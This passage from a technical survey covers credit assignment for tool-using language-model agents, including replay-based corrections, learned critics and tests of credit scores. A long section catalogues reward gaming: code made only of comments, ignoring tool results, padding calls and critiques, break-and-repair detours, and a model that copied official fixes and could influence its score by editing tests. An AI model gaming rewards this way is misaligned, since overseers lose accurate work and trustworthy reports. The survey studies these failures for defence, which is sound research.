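Suppose the network wrongly predicts a credit of 0.2 for P, PCCC-RL replays P a quarter of the time, and, for simplicity, every replay ties. P then gets 0.2 when it isn't replayed and 0.2 + 4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6 when it is. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0, the correct credit.

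A better prediction makes the corrections smaller, but it can't remove the noise in the replays themselves. The variance of the credit is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(d - \Delta)^2$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of a single replay and $\Delta$ is the true credit. Only the second term depends on the prediction. If PCCC-RL replayed P just 5% of the time, the correction would be 20 times the prediction error, and P would occasionally get a credit of −3.8.

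### Why the alternative must not depend on the action

Meng and colleagues also prove that choosing the alternative after seeing the agent's action can bias training, even if every replay is accurate. The result of the alternative branch is a valid baseline only if its average is the same for every action the agent might have taken. If this average is $B(h_t, a_t)$, which depends on the action $a_t$ as well as the history $h_t$, the expected gradient gains an extra term:

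$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t B(h_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

In their example, an agent has two actions, worth 0 and 1. If the method always compares an action with itself, the difference is always zero, so the agent never learns which action is better, even though each comparison is accurate.

CRR's alternative also depends on the agent's action, because it must differ from it. Suppose CRR draws the alternative from the agent's usual policy but rules out the action just taken. The average credit is then the advantage divided by $1 - \pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action. This always has the right sign, but it exaggerates the credit for common actions. The following invented numbers show how it can lead training astray:

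| Action | How often the agent takes it | Chance of success | Advantage | Average credit if the alternative must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the table first | 80% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Write one query that filters and takes the median | 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Answer immediately | 10% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

The single query is the best option, but the average credit over the agent's choices is now 0.16 instead of zero. If training can adjust each action's score separately, an action becomes more likely only when its credit is above that average. The query's credit is below the average, so training would make the query less likely.

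The problem is probably small for CRR in practice, because CRR rules out only the exact tool call the agent made, and most calls can take many slightly different forms. CRR also skips steps where the agent was nearly certain. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their credit matches the advantage only if the alternative may repeat the original action. PCCC-RL avoids the issue by choosing the alternative without using the agent's action.

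### How well the corrections work

To test accuracy, Meng and colleagues built a small artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, where they could calculate the exact credit. The network's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.116, which fell to 0.067 with the replay corrections.

The second figure is for an average of 256 estimates at each decision point. Averaging 256 independent estimates makes the noise 16 times smaller, so a single corrected credit would typically be off by about 1.1, far more than the prediction alone. The corrections remove systematic errors but add much more random noise.

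The noise partly cancels when many steps contribute to one update. In a batch of 2,000 decisions, the relative squared error of the gradient was 0.098 with predictions alone and 0.068 with the corrections. A biased variant without the full correction had the lowest error, 0.056. Unbiased credit therefore isn't always the best choice when data is limited.

The main training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks of questions that require several linked facts. An answer counted only if it was correct and cited all the supporting evidence. PCCC-RL scored 56.71% on HotpotQA and 36.82% on MuSiQue. A baseline that had the same access to replays, but used a network's predictions as credit without correcting them, scored 4.19 percentage points lower on HotpotQA and 3.86 lower on MuSiQue. PCCC-RL did better than this baseline in all eight pairs of training runs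 on both benchmarks.

In a stricter test, both updating rules used the same replays and made one update from the same starting point. PCCC-RL's advantage over uncorrected predictions was only 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither difference was statistically significant. The correction may need many updates to make a difference, but this test doesn't confirm that it caused the larger gains.

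Simpler replay also came close to PCCC-RL. Meng and colleagues adapted C3, the method from the section on difference rewards, to a single agent. It trailed PCCC-RL by 0.89 points on both benchmarks and was slightly ahead on a third, 2WikiMultiHopQA. At the highest computing budget compared on MuSiQue, both C3 and a version that spread replays evenly over the steps beat PCCC-RL. Choosing replays carefully seems to help most when the budget is small.

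Replay also can't correct a faulty grader, because the same grader scores both branches. When 20% of the verifier's labels in training were wrong, PCCC-RL's score on MuSiQue fell to 30.21%, about the same as the baseline with the same replay access.

### Learning to predict what replay would show

A model can also replace replay entirely during training. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different decision, how to compress tool output. Its data-analysis agent accumulates so much output that a separate policy has to compress it. If the policy removes something the agent needs later, the agent has to call the tool again.

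TRACER trains a model to predict the number of repeated calls and the total tokens used. For each tool output, it compares the predicted cost at the chosen level of compression with the predicted cost of keeping that output in full. The credit is the immediate saving minus any predicted extra cost:

$$\text{credit}_i = \text{tokens saved}_i - \big[\hat{C}(\text{chosen}) - \hat{C}(\text{keep output } i)\big]$$

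apart from the weights that TRACER puts on the terms. This is a counterfactual comparison, but both of its outcomes are predictions.

Lin and colleagues checked the predictions by replaying the agent with and without each change. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.66, and 84% of the predictions had the right sign. Each measurement averaged only three pairs of runs, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the replays. Adding these credits to training raised the agent's success rate by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the compression method.

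The results don't show whether a similar model could assign credit to the agent's own actions. TRACER only predicts the effects of keeping more or less of a known output, which is a much less open-ended task than predicting what would have happened if the agent had run a different query.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) presents CARL, which trains a critic to predict the chance of a correct final answer before and after each use of a tool. As in VinePPO, a step's credit is the change in estimated value, but CARL gets its estimates from the critic, without replays or simulated alternatives. The final answer's credit is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction.

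In the order-value run, a perfect critic would predict 0.55 before F, 0.8 after F, 0.9 after C, and still 0.9 after P. So F would get 0.25, C would get 0.1, P would get nothing, and the correct answer would get the remaining 0.1. Unlike information gain, this method gives F credit even though F printed nothing.

A real critic can make mistakes that replay would not. If runs with a printed answer usually succeeded in the past, the critic might predict a 0.95 chance of success after P and give P credit. The credit for a tool call also includes any luck in what the tool returned, since the critic makes its next prediction after reading the output.

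CARL works with a critic, even though critics did badly in VinePPO's tests. Kumar and colleagues point out that their critic makes only a handful of predictions per run, at points where the context has changed substantially. They also train it on the agent's earlier attempts, with and without tools, before using it to assign credit. Skipping this training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA by about 9 points.

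The critic's intermediate predictions seem to help. With the 3-billion-parameter model, CARL averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks. When each segment's credit was instead the final reward minus the critic's earlier prediction, the average fell to 40.9%.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, CARL scored 6.7 points higher than PPO on three search benchmarks. It also used tools on 38.6% of the questions the model could answer without them, compared with 82.6% for PPO. The credit rule may not explain the whole gain, because CARL differs from the PPO baseline in other ways, including having the agent replace raw tool output with a short extract.

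### When replay is impossible

Replay works best for tools such as search over a fixed collection, code in a sandbox, and simulators, and is much harder with live services. A website may change between the two branches, and nobody can undo a sent email or a payment. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a faithful emulator.

Small differences between branches are often tolerable. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation between branches fell from 0.57 to 0.36, but TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. This random variation adds noise without favouring either branch, whereas a change left behind by the first branch, such as a deleted file, would bias the comparison.

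Whether a task allows replay also depends on the software around it. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) treated Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, as environments whose intermediate states are hard to save and restore. A year later, CRR replayed similar software tasks using a lighter kind of sandbox. It trained only on tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns, so its results provide little evidence about tasks that don't replay reliably.

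Without replay, a developer has to rely on learned predictions or on logs that meet the conditions described earlier. As a compromise, the developer can build a replayable copy of part of the system and test the predictions there. The test supports using the predictions on the live system only if the copy behaves like the live system.

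## How an agent can earn credit without helping

*Gaming* a step credit means earning it without making a good outcome more likely, and it requires no intent. Useless actions spread through training whenever the credit rule happens to pay for them. Different rules leave room for different kinds of gaming:

| What earns credit | How to earn it without helping |
|---|---|
| Output that resembles the answer | Print the answer again |
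| Valid tool calls or citations | Call tools and ignore what they return |
| Covering a reference list of steps | Try everything, often more than once |
| Steps that change something | Take idle actions that have some visible effect |

### Printing the answer again

Scoring steps by word overlap with the answer gives P the most credit in the order-value run, but the agent's gain from printing depends on how training uses the scores. If training uses them to divide a fixed reward of 1, the total stays at 1 however often the agent prints, though training each step on its own share would still reinforce the printing. If training adds the scores to the reward, P raises the run's bonus from 0.22 to 1.08, and printing the sentence again raises it to 1.94.

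No one seems to have documented an agent that learned to print its answer for credit, so this remains a predicted failure. Perhaps few training methods have given agents the opportunity. The closest observed cases involve code that does nothing.

### Tool calls for show

*DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes an early attempt to teach Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to write code through reinforcement learning alone. The model's first programs were often buggy, and it gradually stopped writing code. With a bonus for generating code, it initially wrote programs that worked. After more training, it ended up writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. *CodeDance* (2025) reports similar comment-only programs from a model rewarded for every successful tool call.

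Rewarding restraint can instead make an agent stop using tools, as happened when *S1-VL* (2026) first gave its model a perfect tool score for making no calls. A bonus for making at least one call solved this. But the model in *DeepEyesV2* earned a similar bonus by writing a block of comments, so such a bonus can ensure that the agent calls a tool but not that the call is useful.

Anyone reading the run can see that a program made of comments is useless. A search whose results the agent ignores is harder to spot, because the query and the results may both look sensible. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use*. They retrained DeepResearcher, a web research agent, with a larger set of tools, and rewarded it only for correct formatting and answers. The agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages a search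 finds.

That imbalance doesn't prove the searches were useless. In a more telling test, the researchers replaced the text returned by a tool with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. An agent trained with the researchers' method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say the contrast holds across questions, but they show one example and give no rates.

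A related problem occurred in GPT-5.1, according to an OpenAI text that the forum user Jayjader quotes. A training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

Proof-of-Use tries to make the agent depend on what its tools return. After each call, the agent must say whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the documents it will use. Its reward has three parts:

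- The *citation reward* is +1 if the verdict and citations are consistent and the cited documents exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The *evidence reward* tests whether the verdict depends on the documents. If the agent said "yes", the method swaps the cited text for something unrelated and rewards a fall in the model's probability of saying "yes". If the agent said "no", the method inserts a relevant-looking text and rewards a rise.
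- The *answer reward* begins mostly as a judge's rating of how well the cited documents support the answer. It shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

The citation reward would be easy to game on its own, because an agent that always says "no" and cites nothing gets +1 every time. The evidence reward is much harder to fake because it involves an intervention. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the swap, the agent earns 0.6. However, this measures only whether the verdict depends on the text, so an agent could learn to assess documents correctly and then ignore them when answering. The inserted text also doesn't have to be true, so rewarding a rise could teach the agent to trust anything that looks relevant.

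According to a judge, the trained Proof-of-Use agent answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions and 78.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for DeepResearcher with the larger set of tools. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The Proof-of-Use agent had also learned from examples written by GPT-5, but with training on those examples alone, it scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA.

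### Covering a list by trying everything

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools. One experiment rewarded only *recall*, the share of the reference solution's tool calls that the agent also made. The agent gamed this reward, reaching 98% recall by making 18.3 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of its attempts it ran out of calls before giving an answer.

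Rewarding *precision* as well fixed the problem. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that belong to the reference solution. With this added reward, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the reference average. The experiment skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples to expose this kind of problem, so rewarding recall alone might do less damage in ordinary training.

The Sim-RL score of Ni and colleagues already discourages extra calls, because they increase its denominator. If an agent makes both calls in a two-call reference solution and adds an unrelated third, its score falls from 1 to 2/3. *Synthesize and Reward* points out a different loophole in its own coverage score, which checks a call's function and argument names but not the argument values. An agent can therefore fill in the wrong values and still get full coverage credit.

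Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble with recall in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained reward models that compare two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward measured how well these critiques matched critiques written by people. When this part used recall, the models wrote more and more critiques, and their training reward rose while their benchmark scores fell.

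Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which combines recall with precision. In longer training runs, the models began repeating identical critiques. The reward for critiques rose, while the reward for choosing the right response fell. F1 should penalize padding, but a language model did the matching, and it may have counted each repetition as another match. The researchers instructed the matching model to check for repetition first. They don't say how often either failure occurred.

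### Idle actions and a learned score

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a hand-written rule with a learned score on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The rule gives a step 0 if it is invalid, has no effect, or repeats an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise.

The learned score comes from Jev 1.13, a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The researchers ask it whether each step made progress towards completing the task. They turn its answer $p$ into a credit,

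$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all attempts at the task. They then add $c$ to the step's GRPO score, and they treat the scores from the rule in the same way.

After 60 training updates, the agent trained with the rule succeeded in 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for the learned score. With the rule, the agent quickly learned to avoid actions with no effect, but it spent more of its steps looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. These actions satisfy the rule because they return some text, though they do nothing for the task. With the learned score, they fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

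This doesn't show that the learned score is hard to game in general. The researchers had already ruled out several likely tricks, because their question to Jev excludes repeated steps, pointless returns and objects the task doesn't need. They also checked for gaming and found that failed attempts almost never had a higher average score than the typical successful attempt. Jev has access to each attempt's outcome, though, which could explain part of that pattern. This effect seems limited, since the outcome explained 7% of the variation in scores and the kind of step explained 39%.

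The same score discouraged the agent from buying on WebShop, a simulated online shop, although the agent can't complete the task without buying something. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev's scores averaged 0.08 for purchases and 0.46 for searches. Credit was measured against the overall mean of 0.20, so buying earned negative credit. In a pilot run, the number of purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts after only three updates. Jev's low scores were probably accurate for most of those purchases, but they let the agent earn more credit by avoiding the step at which it could fail.

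Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The credit then favours good purchases over bad ones without favouring searching over buying. The final agent succeeded in 72.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 59.1% for GRPO.

### Credit as a weight and credit as a reward

Whether an agent can game a credit depends on how training uses it as well as how it is defined. Training can use a credit as a *weight*, which scales the update for its own step only. It can also use the credit as a *reward*, adding up the credits in a run and reinforcing actions according to the total.

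Weighting each step by a credit preserves the true gradient if the credit's average for each action equals the advantage plus an amount that is the same for every action in that situation. The credit from Jev also affects only its own step, but it rates progress instead of estimating the advantage. Fan and colleagues therefore warn that it "can change what the policy converges to", and in the shop it pushed the agent away from buying.

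As a reward, even an exact counterfactual credit can lead the agent astray. Suppose the credit for step $t$ is $R - b_t$, where $b_t$ is the expected outcome without the step. Over a run of $T$ steps, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b_t) = T R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t$$

The agent can increase this total by making success more likely, which raises $R$. It can also increase the total by arranging its work so that everything fails if any one step is missing, which lowers the $b_t$.

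Suppose a research agent can choose between two plans. The *fragile plan* has two steps that are both necessary. The *redundant plan* looks up the same fact in two sources, either of which is usually enough.

| | Fragile plan | Redundant plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success with both steps | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Success with one step | 0 | 0.8 |
| Success with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out credit of each step | 0.8 | 0.15 |
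| Sum of leave-one-out credits | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.8 | 0.95 |

An agent rewarded with the sum of its leave-one-out credits would choose the fragile plan, which fails four times as often. The Shapley values rank the plans correctly, because they always add up to the difference between having all the steps and having none. (Splitting or duplicating steps can still move credit from one step to another.)

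Using the leave-one-out credits as weights doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the method removes a step from the finished run, the step that begins the fragile plan gets 0.8 and the step that begins the redundant plan gets 0.15. The order is still wrong because the method subtracts a different $b_t$ for each plan. If it instead returns to the point before the agent chose a plan and samples a new action there, it compares both plans with the same alternative. If that alternative succeeds half the time, the fragile plan gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the redundant plan gets 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

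The choice of alternative also determines whether these replayed credits can safely serve as rewards. With a fixed default action $d$, the average credit of a later step is

$$V(s) - Q(s, d)$$

The average credit depends on the situation $s$, which the agent's earlier actions helped to create, so the agent could collect more credit by steering into situations where the default would fail. If the alternative is instead a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, the average credit is $V(s) - V(s) = 0$ in every situation, and adding the later credits only makes training noisier.

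### Breaking something and repairing it

Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of success after filtering the table. It deletes the filtered table, which lowers the chance to 0.2, and then restores it, which brings the chance back to 0.6. If credit is the change in the chance of success, the deletion gets −0.4 and the restoration gets +0.4, so the two steps together earn zero credit.

If the method sets negative credits to zero, the detour earns 0.4, and the agent can repeat it as often as its turn limit allows. This matters most when training passes later credit back to earlier steps, because the deletion then receives credit for the repair. If the clipped credit were used as a weight instead, it wouldn't reward the deletion directly, but it would no longer penalize it.

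Scoring steps by removing them from the finished run also gives the detour credit, even without clipping. Without the repair, the chance of success would be 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the repair gets 0.4. Without the deletion, there would be nothing to repair and the chance would still be 0.6, so the deletion gets zero. The Shapley values are −0.2 for the deletion and +0.2 for the repair, which again cancel.

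No published training run seems to show an agent doing this, on purpose or by accident, but some methods, such as AgentBrew, discard negative credits. AgentBrew's agent learns from recorded runs, so it can't stage new repairs while it trains. The TIPS variant that rewarded only new highs would prevent this, because returning to 0.6 is not a new high. *TACO* keeps negative credits. It has the agent answer once without a tool's result and once with it, and penalizes the call if the result made the answer worse.

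### Potential-based shaping

The cancellation in the example is an instance of an older result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives its form:

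$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later reward. The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any score that depends only on the situation. As in TIPS, everything in the middle cancels when we add up the discounted extra rewards over a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

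If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, so no detour, idle action or choice of plan can increase it.

This works with discounting too. Let the potential be the chance of success and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Breaking the table gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42, and repairing it on the next turn gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34. With the second turn discounted, the total is −0.42 + 0.9 × 0.34 = −0.114. Doing nothing gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06 per turn, so two turns give the same discounted total, −0.06 + 0.9 × (−0.06) = −0.114.

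CARL's credits have this form without the discount, because each credit is the change in the critic's prediction over one step, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. Suppose the critic wrongly raises its prediction by 0.05 after P. If training adds up the credits from each step onwards, the error adds nothing to P's total on average, because the later credits are 0.05 lower in total. If training weights each step by its own credit alone, P keeps the undeserved 0.05 and the agent learns to print. Errors in a potential therefore do more harm when the credits are used as weights than when they are used as rewards, while the opposite can be true of leave-one-out credits for the two plans.

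Fan and colleagues note that scores like Jev's are not potential-based shaping. These scores rate the action itself, so a step that undoes an earlier one doesn't necessarily cancel the credit the earlier step received.

The theorem also guarantees only that shaping leaves the same policies optimal under the agent's existing reward, even if that reward is flawed. Osei trained a simulated cleaning robot that could either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted cells that looked clean, with potential-based shaping to speed up learning. The trained robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor and put no dirt in the bin. The shaping didn't cause this, since a hand-written policy that always hid dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and one that put it in the bin scored 23.9.

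Osei then penalized the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt it had not delivered. The new robot covered no dirt and disposed of two of the four pieces. It also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt, so the penalties may not explain the whole improvement.

### Defences that help a little

Most developers rely on simpler protections, such as crediting each achievement only once. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) credits the first call that meets a goal and treats later attempts at that goal as duplicates, much like SCPO's forward-only rule and STAMP's first-appearance rule. This stops an agent from earning more credit by repetition, but a useless step that happens to match a goal still earns credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their version limits the size of such mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the agent improves.

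A cap on step credit, like STAMP's limit of 10%, also limits what an agent can gain without helping. But it limits the credit for useful steps just as tightly, so a tight cap protects training mainly by making step credit less important.

Another option is to use step credit only for penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards agents for following good workflows, such as fixing a bug and testing again, and a judge checks some of these. The paper warns that an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times, so it adds automatic checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. Each check scores 0 or −1, so an agent can't earn credit from it, but the agent can still earn the judge's rewards with a trick the checks don't cover.

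*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the agent reaches the real goal. Otherwise, an agent that earns points for filling in form fields may fill them in repeatedly and never submit the form. This rule is only as reliable as the test of success. In their main design, Wang and colleagues give credit for critiques only when the model chooses the right response. But with two responses to choose from, a model can often be right by luck or for bad reasons, and 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques. Applied strictly, the rule also gives no step credit for good steps in failed attempts.

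Developers can also phase out the step credit. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos and used a judge to reward habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. When the weight on these habit rewards stayed fixed, the rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The paper suggests that the agents used up their turns on the rewarded habits. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. With this schedule, agents averaged 0.568 on three types of task, barely above the 0.559 of agents trained on the outcome alone.

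### When the final reward is the problem

If an agent can game the final reward, accurate counterfactual credit will reinforce the step that did it.

*Maco-RL* (2026) found several examples in training and evaluation on programming tasks. On a task from the Django web framework, the model used the version-control command "git show" to look up the official fix, then changed the function. On other tasks, it copied the missing code from a build folder or a second copy of the source. Suppose looking up the fix raises the chance of passing the tests from 0.3 to 0.9. Replay would correctly give the lookup a credit of 0.6, and training would make such lookups more common. Shapley values would also give the lookup a large share of the credit.

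To remedy this, the developers removed the revealing version history, the build files and the spare copies of the code from the environment. They also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent couldn't influence its score by editing them.

### Which attacks pay under which schemes

The following table covers only attacks on the step credit, because none of the schemes in it protects against a flawed final reward. "Observed" means that researchers saw the result in training. "Proved" means that the result follows from the formula, and "argued" means that it also depends on assumptions about the agent, the task or the judge. The last five rows assume exact values. The row for signed changes also assumes that the final answer is credited with the difference between the actual reward and the value just before it, as in CARL.

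| Scheme | Steps that add nothing | Breaking and repairing | Choosing a fragile plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the answer, added to the reward | Reprinting pays (proved, not observed) | Pays if the repair prints the answer again (proved) | No gain (argued) |
| Recall of reference steps | Surplus steps pay (observed) | No gain once a step has matched (proved) | No gain (argued) |
| Bonus for valid or effective actions | Empty code and idle actions pay (observed) | Pays (argued) | No gain (argued) |
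| Judge or learned score | Repeated critiques paid; idle household actions did not (observed) | Depends on the judge (argued) | Depends on the judge (argued) |
| Change in the chance of success, negatives kept, summed | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) |
| Change in the chance of success, negatives set to zero, summed | No gain (proved) | Pays (proved) | Pays only if the plan involves setbacks (proved) |
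| Leave-one-out credits, summed | No gain (proved) | Pays (proved) | Pays (proved) |
| Shapley values, summed | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) |
| Replayed advantage, used as a weight, with an alternative that doesn't depend on the action | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) | No gain (proved) |

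## Tests of whether credit scores find the steps that mattered

In practice, every credit score is an estimate. To check one, researchers need separate evidence about which steps changed the outcome. They have tried replaying steps, asking people which steps mattered, and shuffling the credit to see whether training gets worse.

### What a judge picks when it can see the ending

He et al. collected 499 runs in which a coding agent searched one of 12 software projects for the files that needed changing. For 70 of these runs, they had GPT-5.5 pick the step most responsible for the outcome, once given the whole run and its outcome, and once given only the first 60% of the run without the outcome.

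Showing the judge the whole run moved its choice to a later step in 59 runs and to an earlier step in one. The average position of the chosen step moved from 21% to 75% of the way through the run. The choices of two other judge models also moved later on the 23 runs that all three judged.

Later events can mislead a judge because they are partly caused by the step being judged. Suppose we want to know whether filtering the table helps, and we compare only runs in which the agent later printed the correct median. Nearly all of those runs succeed, with or without the filter, so the filter appears useless. But the filter helps by making the correct median more likely, and we can't see that effect if we look only at runs that have the correct median.

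A less obvious problem arises when a later event has two causes. Suppose half of the tables are messy, regardless of whether the agent filters, and a messy table lowers the chance of success by 0.3. The agent takes a second look at a table if it skipped the filter or if the table is messy, but this never changes the result.

| | Clean table | Messy table | All runs | Runs with a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
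| Success with the filter | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Success without the filter | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Apparent effect of filtering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Among the runs with a second look, all the filtered ones had messy tables but only half of the unfiltered ones did, which makes filtering look less useful than it is. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, and He and colleagues use the term for the shift in their judges' choices. But collider bias can distort a comparison in either direction, so the example with the printed median explains more directly why judges would favour late steps.

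Part of the shift comes from the design of the experiment. The judge with the partial view could not choose any step in the last 40% of the run, so a judge that picked visible steps at random would move from an average position of 30% to 50% when shown the whole run. The observed shift was 54 percentage points, much larger than those 20 points. But the full-view judge's average position of 75% means that more than a third of its choices fell in the part that the other judge never saw, and some of those late steps may have been decisive. A cleaner test would vary how much the judges see but have them choose among the same steps.

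Explaining why a particular run succeeded requires looking at later events, and the exact hindsight ratio uses the outcome without bias. But using later events is a mistake when someone treats the judge's choice of step as an estimate of how much that step changed the chance of success when it was taken.

### Relevant steps and steps that mattered

When the judge saw the whole run, 90% of its choices were steps that opened or revealed a file that needed changing, compared with 41% of all steps. Among these steps, the judge again preferred later ones. Always picking the last such step matched the judge's exact choice in 24% of runs, compared with about 5% for picking at random. The preference for files that needed changing was clear in only two of the three judges, making it less consistent across models than the shift towards later steps.

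He and colleagues conclude that judges measure relevance instead of causal contribution. But a relevant step may also have mattered, since an agent often finds what it needs by opening the right file. To separate relevance from causal contribution, they tried to use replay to determine what each step caused.

One study chose five points in each of 38 runs and had the agent finish the task eight times from each point. The score was the share of the correct files that the agent found. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

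This doesn't mean that no step mattered, because eight replays can detect only large effects. The average variance between replays was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.034}{8}} \approx 0.09$$

An effect would have to be about 0.18 to be significant in a single test. If only one of the 190 effects were real, it would have to be about 0.32 to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Few single steps have an effect that large when the agent usually finds the files anyway. At half of the points, all eight replays got the same score. Variation among replays depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on how far into the run they started.

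Replay can do better with more reruns, such as the 128 per decision that Surio and colleagues used. But even eight replays per point took He and colleagues 12.7 hours for 38 runs.

The null result also weakens the case against the judges. He and colleagues had planned to treat disagreement between the judge and replay as evidence that the judge was biased. The two disagreed in 68 of 70 runs, but the researchers dropped the measure after realising that disagreement would be about as high if the replay estimates were pure noise. Replay selected from five points and the judge from about 20 steps, so the two would rarely have matched by chance.

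### Asking people which step went wrong

Human labels let researchers test credit scores without replaying runs. In Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, people marked the step where each run went wrong. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent result. Its method trains a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it reads the run. Earlier methods mostly prompt a language model directly, and one of them, CHIEF, first has the model build a graph of causes from the log.

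The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. Some of the teams were built by an algorithm and others by hand.

| Method | Algorithm-built teams (124 runs) | Hand-built teams (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, checking one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The best method misses the labelled step in more than half of the runs in the original benchmark. ReCast does much better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it reaches 91.4%. However, Jin and colleagues trained it on part of Who&When Pro for that test, but on a separate set of runs for the original benchmark. Some of the higher score may come from learning what failures in Who&When Pro usually look like.

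Even perfect agreement with the labels would not show that a method measures causal effects. The benchmark labels the earliest *decisive error*, the first step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is counterfactual, but it compares the step with a correct action, while the advantage compares it with what the agent usually does. If an agent computes the mean instead of the median in every run, that step is a decisive error with an advantage of zero. Each label also marks only one step, so it can't show that two steps shared responsibility or that one mattered more than another.

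The definition also leaves open which corrections count. If any action were allowed, the agent could have succeeded by submitting the right answer immediately, so the first step would always be to blame. Annotators therefore have to decide what a reasonable correction would have been and predict how the run would have gone with it. He and colleagues point out that annotators might all call a step defective even if changing it would not change the outcome. Annotators could also overlook a decisive step because it doesn't look wrong.

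### Measuring the same steps twice

A researcher who uses replay to check other scores should first test whether replay gives consistent results when repeated. Haiyue Zhang (2026) did this in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, using 172 steps from 43 runs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld's household tasks. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey of credit assignment.) At each step, Zhang ran 16 continuations after the agent's actual action and 16 after each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random numbers, which gave two independent sets of results, or banks, and 27,520 continuations in total.

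The effect of a step is the success rate after the actual action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. To see how agreement depends on the number of replays, Zhang compared part or all of the first bank with the whole of the second:

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
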